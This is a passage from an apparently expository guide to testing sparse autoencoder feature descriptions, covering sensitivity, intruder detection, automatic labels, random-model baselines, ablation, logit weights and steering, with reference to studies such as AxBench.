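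Tian and colleagues also found that average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 in those with a million. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) attribute a similar decline in TopK SAEs to k, the number of highest-scoring features kept for each input. They tested whether features still fired after the input was paraphrased. Raising k from 32 to 128 reduced the sensitivity of rare features from 0.645 to 0.497, while the total number of features in the SAE made little difference. Many rare features score just above the cutoff, so a small change in wording can push them below it.

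The two studies disagree about the effect of the number of active features. Tian and colleagues found higher average sensitivity when more features were active, but they averaged over rare and common features and tested newly written texts rather than paraphrases. A feature in a TopK SAE can stop firing because other features outscored it, even if the text still contains what it responds to, so a dashboard reader is safer trying several paraphrases than relying on one.

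### Testing a feature without describing it

A failed test can mean that the feature has no consistent meaning or that the reader described it badly. *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) separates these possibilities with a task called intruder detection. A person sees five short passages, four that activate a feature and one that doesn't, and picks the odd one out. Guessing gives 20% accuracy. The four activating passages come from the same tenth of the feature's activations when ranked by strength.

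The researchers played the game themselves on 105 features from a small model, SmolLM2 135M. They were right 64% of the time overall and 78% of the time for the strongest firings. One third of the features scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%. Scores from Claude 3.5 Sonnet correlated with the human ones at 0.83, so a language model can do much of this scoring. Another version, which needs less compute, uses a small text-embedding model to check whether activating passages are more similar to each other than to other passages. Its scores correlated with the human ones at 0.78.

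In a variation, all five passages activated the feature, but one, the intruder, came from a different range of activation strengths. When the intruder was among the weakest firings and the other four were among the strongest, Llama 3.1 70B identified it 51% of the time. So weak firings often look different from strong ones, even to a reader who hasn't been given a description of the feature.

A colleague can play the basic game with passages copied from a dashboard. The game shows whether the examples have something recognizable in common, but not what that is. Paulo and Belrose drew their intruders from passages that activate other features, so most were probably easy to spot by topic. A high score doesn't rule out a description that is too broad, and the game doesn't measure sensitivity.

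### Adjusting the display until a pattern appears

For April Fools' Day 2024, McDougall and Bloom published a set of joke feature interpretations. One feature seemed to fire at only a few distinct strengths, so they read 1.0 as a dot, 2.0 as a dash, and 0.2 and 0.0 as the gaps between letters and words. The activations then spelled "let me out of the box" four times in Morse code. Another feature fired on DNA but otherwise made no sense. They widened the displayed context twice and concluded that the feature fired on DNA from the brown rat, particularly Japanese variants.

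In both jokes, the interpreters change the display after seeing the data and stop when they like the result. There are 24 ways to assign four strengths to four symbols, before choosing the cutoffs between strengths. Wider context also gives readers more words in which to notice a coincidence. If each of twenty display settings independently had a 5% chance of showing a convincing but accidental pattern, the chance that at least one did would be 64%.

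It's fine to change the display, and full passages are often more informative than snippets. But any pattern that appears after the change is a new hypothesis, and the examples it came from can't confirm it. The reader should write the hypothesis down, keep the display settings fixed, and test it on passages that weren't used to form it. If it fails, "unclear" is an acceptable label for the feature.

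### Why an automatic label is not a second opinion

A language model usually writes a feature's automatic label from some of the feature's activating examples. A person who reads the same examples and agrees with the label confirms only that those examples suggest that meaning. The meaning may not hold for the other 99% of firings, or for texts on which the feature didn't fire.

A label is more credible if it holds up on data that wasn't used to write it. In 2023 Bricken and colleagues had Claude write explanations and then use them to predict activations on unseen tokens, with half of the test passages drawn from across the activation intervals. They also had a model use the explanations to recognize tokens that a feature promotes. The model was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. The second test is more independent because the explanations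 were based only on activations.

Even a label with a good score may be too broad. When Tian and colleagues added automatic descriptions to their text-writing prompt, the new passages were less likely to trigger the feature. Scores can be inflated partly because the test texts that don't activate the feature are often unrelated to the concept, so even a vague label can distinguish them from the texts that do. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) describes a "search" feature whose score overstated how well the label fitted. Harder test texts might have included cases of searching that didn't activate the feature.

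Researchers have tried several remedies. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) tests labels on non-activating sentences that closely resemble the activating ones. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the labelling model ten documents that activate the feature and ten that don't, and tells it to also read the words before each activation. The filtering instructions in *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) warn the judging model about vague labels such as "important words".

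Even with better labels, the automated interpretability score can be nearly as high for partly random SAEs as for fully trained ones. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), SAEs with partly random components scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones.

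## Checking whether the model uses the feature

A feature can fire on a clear concept, with high specificity and sensitivity, even if the model makes little use of it. An SAE learns from activations, which contain patterns from the text as well as the results of the model's processing. Suppose a model receives two numbers that, plotted as a point, always fall on the same curve in the training data, but it processes each number separately. The curve will still show up in the activations, and an SAE may learn features for parts of it, although nothing in the model depends on the curve. On a dashboard, the activation examples for these features would look as convincing as those for features the model uses.

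If changing the feature affects the output in ways that fit the feature's description, that is evidence about the model and not only about the text, because the SAE was not trained on those effects.

### Clear features without a trained model

To see how much structure comes from the text alone, researchers can train an SAE on a language model that has learned nothing. Bricken and colleagues did this in 2023 by shuffling the entries of each weight matrix in their one-layer model. Many of the features fired on a single token, such as "span", "file" or "nature". Others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of code or other recognizable contexts, and the researchers couldn't make much sense of them. They concluded that training had given the activations a richer structure than the text alone would.

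*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar test on several Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Llama 3.1 70B wrote explanations for 100 features from each SAE, then used them to judge whether highlighted tokens activated the feature. In many settings, the scores for randomized models were close to those for trained ones. The randomized models' scores fell to about chance when the researchers gave every occurrence of a token a new random input vector, so that the model could no longer detect repeated words.

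Model size may explain why the two studies came out differently. As Heap and colleagues point out, automatic scores also separated trained from random models well in the one-layer case of 2023. Among the Pythia models, the randomized versions scored relatively low at the smallest sizes, but the gap narrowed in larger models. To measure how simple the features were, Heap and colleagues calculated the entropy of each feature's activation over different tokens:

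H = −Σ_v p_v log p_v

Here p_v is the share of the feature's total activation in its top activating examples that falls on token v. A feature that fires on only one token has an entropy of zero. Entropy rose in the later layers of trained models. It was generally lower in randomized models, whose features tended to fire on one or a few tokens. Such features are easy to explain, and the automatic score doesn't penalize them for being simple. Heap and colleagues don't claim that SAEs learn nothing extra from a trained model.

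*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* instead randomizes parts of the SAE and leaves the language model fully trained, so its results don't conflict with either study. In one test, causal editing, the researchers copied feature activations from one token to another, for example from "Tokyo" to "Paris", to make the model place Paris in Japan without changing the language it associates with Paris. SAEs whose decoder directions had to stay near their random starting points scored 0.73, while fully trained SAEs scored 0.72, so a successful edit is weak evidence that the SAE has found the model's own features.

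However, the limit on those directions was loose, since a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 lets a direction turn by up to 37 degrees during training. SAEs with completely fixed random directions scored only 0.57 to 0.62 in the comparable runs. The edits could also change many features at once, so they don't test the description of any single feature.

### Three tests, from cheap to expensive

| Test | Supports the description | Counts against it | Leaves the question open |
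|---|---|---|---|
| Logit weights | The most promoted tokens fit the concept and stand apart from the rest | A clear group of promoted tokens fits a different concept | The weights are small, or the feature may act through later layers |
| Ablation on real text | Tokens that fit the concept become harder to predict | Only predictions unrelated to the concept change | Nothing changes, perhaps because other features do the same job |
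| Steering | The model writes fluent text about the concept | The model writes fluent text about something else | The text breaks down, or changes only at extreme strengths |

Logit weights require no text. Ablation takes two passes through the model for each text, one with the feature and one without. Steering requires many generated passages and someone to judge them.

### What logit weights can miss

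For A/1/3450, the Arabic-script feature, the histogram of logit weights has a large peak at zero and a much smaller one far to the right. The smaller peak consists mainly of Arabic characters and the tokens that begin them. Bricken and colleagues suspected that the central peak mostly reflects interference from other features. A dashboard always lists about ten promoted tokens, even if no group stands apart in the histogram, so it's worth checking the histogram before interpreting the list.

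The researchers gave three reasons why logit weights might overstate a feature's effect. The weights may be too small to matter even when multiplied by the activation. The feature may fire only where other features make the promoted tokens extremely unlikely. Their formula may also approximate layer norm poorly.

The other features matter because the effect of a logit increase depends on the token's starting probability. Adding 3 to a token's logit multiplies its odds by e³, or about 20. This raises a probability of 5% to about 51%, but a probability of one in a million only to about 20 in a million.

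What a feature responds to often seems related to what it promotes. Bricken and colleagues tested whether explanations based only on activations could be used to distinguish promoted tokens from random ones. Accuracy was 74% for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% by chance. But the test ignores how strongly the tokens are promoted, and since 74% is an average, many features could still have no visible connection between the two.

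A dashboard can mislead even when the tokens a feature fires on perfectly match those with its highest logit weights. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) describes a layer 8 feature in a Gemma 2 model that fires on the word "primary" and whose five highest logit weights are also for versions of "primary". Strongly amplifying the feature made the model mostly repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". The feature affects the model, but not by promoting the tokens with the highest logit weights on its dashboard.

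A layer 22 feature showed the opposite pattern. It did not fire on the tokens with its highest logit weights, which were forms of "hair", yet amplifying it produced fluent text about a girl with messy hair. In the researchers' random samples from two Gemma 2 models, features like the "primary" one were typical in the first half of the layers, and features like the "hair" one were typical in the last third. Logit weights are therefore a better guide to a feature's effect on output in late layers than in early ones.

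### Ablation on real text

Ablation and steering both replace a feature's activation with a chosen value, a:

x′ = x + (a − f_i(x)) d_i

Here x is the original activation vector, f_i(x) is the feature's activation and d_i is its decoder direction. Ablation sets a to zero, while steering sets it to a high value. The formula leaves everything else in x unchanged, including the part that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Some implementations pass on only the SAE's reconstruction, which can change the output even if the feature has no effect. The appropriate baseline is then an unedited reconstruction.

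For each token in a text, the effect of the feature is:

effect = log p(token, feature on) − log p(token, feature off)

A positive number means the feature helped the prediction. The results for A/1/3450 fit its description. When Bricken and colleagues switched it off in a short Arabic passage, every token in Arabic script became harder to predict, while a full stop became easier. The feature helped predict Arabic script both near its maximum activation and at about half of it, and helped more at higher activations. The only tokens it made less likely were punctuation marks shared with other scripts.

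Ablation can also explain a firing that looks like a mistake. The researchers' DNA feature fires on the apostrophe and hyphen in "5'-TCT", which are not part of the sequence. Switching the feature off made the model worse at predicting the letters that follow, so the feature was already helping to predict the DNA before the sequence began.

A result of zero is harder to interpret. Several features respond to Arabic script, and if one can make up for the loss of another, ablating them one at a time may change little even though the model relies on the group. Ablating them together would test this. The feature may also affect something that the chosen texts don't contain.

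### When the average hides opposite effects

Suppose ablation shows that a feature raises the log-probability of the correct token by 2 in 70 texts and lowers it by 1 in another 30. The average effect is +1.1, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.8 to 1.4. The narrow interval shows that the average is well measured, but it can make the support for the description look stronger than it is, because the feature hurt the prediction in almost a third of the texts.

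One researcher ran into this kind of illusion with a feature from an attention-output SAE. The task was indirect object identification, in which a model must complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Mary might come first in half of a typical test set and John in the other half. A feature that tracks name order could help in one half and hurt in the other, but still have a positive average effect if it helps more than it hurts. The researcher guessed that name order did not unduly influence the wider circuit, but had not tested this rigorously.

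The same problem appeared when researchers tested a steering vector, a direction added to a model's activations, on questions about gun rights. The average response rose smoothly as they made the vector stronger, but a significant fraction of individual examples moved the opposite way.

It therefore helps to plot the effect for every text and read the ones where it is most negative. Those texts may have something in common, such as the order of names, that calls for a narrower description. Because the new description would be based on a pattern found after the fact, it needs to be tested on new texts.

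### Steering

Bricken and colleagues prompted their one-layer model with the numbers 1 to 10 and set feature A/1/3450 to its highest observed value. The model then generated Arabic script, which matches the feature's description, although nothing in the prompt called for it. Steering can thus show a feature's effect on texts where the feature is inactive, which ablation would miss.

Steering can't show how much the model relies on the feature in ordinary text. High steering values can also push activations far outside their usual range. When Arad and colleagues turned the "hair" feature up too far, the model repeated "hair". It's sensible to start with values that the feature reaches on real text and increase them gradually. Steering with a random direction of the same size as a comparison helps separate the feature's effect from general disruption.

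### The dispute over AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) cast doubt on steering with SAE features. It compared ways of making two Gemma 2 models work a given concept into their answers. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on its use of the concept, its fluency and how well it followed the instruction. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is low if any one of them is low. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.894 on average. LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small number of extra weights, scored 0.615, and steering with SAE features scored 0.165.

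These scores show that the SAE features were poor tools for the task, but not why. The concepts came from Neuronpedia's automatic labels, and a feature with a wrong label will score badly even if it has a strong and consistent effect on something else. Wu and colleagues attributed part of the poor result to the labels.

When the researchers used labelled examples to choose the feature that best detected each concept, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, where 0.5 is chance, but the steering score fell slightly to 0.157. Evidently a feature can detect a concept well but be poor at steering the model to produce it, like the "primary" feature.

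Arad and colleagues replied that steering works better with features chosen for their effect on the output. They amplified each feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and measured how much this raised the probability of its promoted tokens. At layer 20 of the larger Gemma model, keeping only features with a high score on this test gave a steering score of 0.546, compared with 0.191 in AxBench. Part of that gain did not come from the selection, because their own run without it scored 0.293. The filtered score also covers only the features that passed, while the competing methods were scored on all the concepts. Prompting still scored much higher, at 1.075.

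In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) went further and replaced the labels as well. They matched features to the tags that users put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", and kept the 50 best matches that passed a test of their effect on the output. They then tuned the steering strength for each feature. On several forums, the features scored about as well as LoRA did in AxBench, though prompting still did better. On the concept rating alone, the features scored almost as well as prompting.

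The concept rating matters most for interpretation because it is the only one of the three that depends on the label. Removing the test of output effects made only a modest difference, so features chosen for when they fired usually also produced the matching topic. This is good evidence for the selected labels but not for the labels of typical features, because the researchers kept only the best matches. The selected features also steered better than random ones when both kept their original Neuronpedia labels, so the improvement didn't come from relabelling alone. The automatic judge made mistakes, sometimes giving a concept rating of zero to text that matched the label.

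Other work also finds that interpretable features are not always effective for steering. *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* (2025) reports a rank correlation of about 0.3 between how interpretable SAEs are and how well they steer. Ignoring ties, the more interpretable of two SAEs would steer better about 65% of the time. Choosing features by how much they change the next-token distribution improved steering by 52.52% over Arad and colleagues' method. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also finds that the features most strongly associated with a behaviour are not always the best for steering it.

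Prompting outperforms steering, which is a good reason to control a model with prompts, but this doesn't show that a feature's description is wrong. To test a "baseball" label, a researcher can mix a set of answers steered with that feature with unsteered answers and sets steered with other features, then ask a reader who hasn't seen the labels to describe what each set has in common. The label passes if the reader identifies baseball only in the set steered with that feature.
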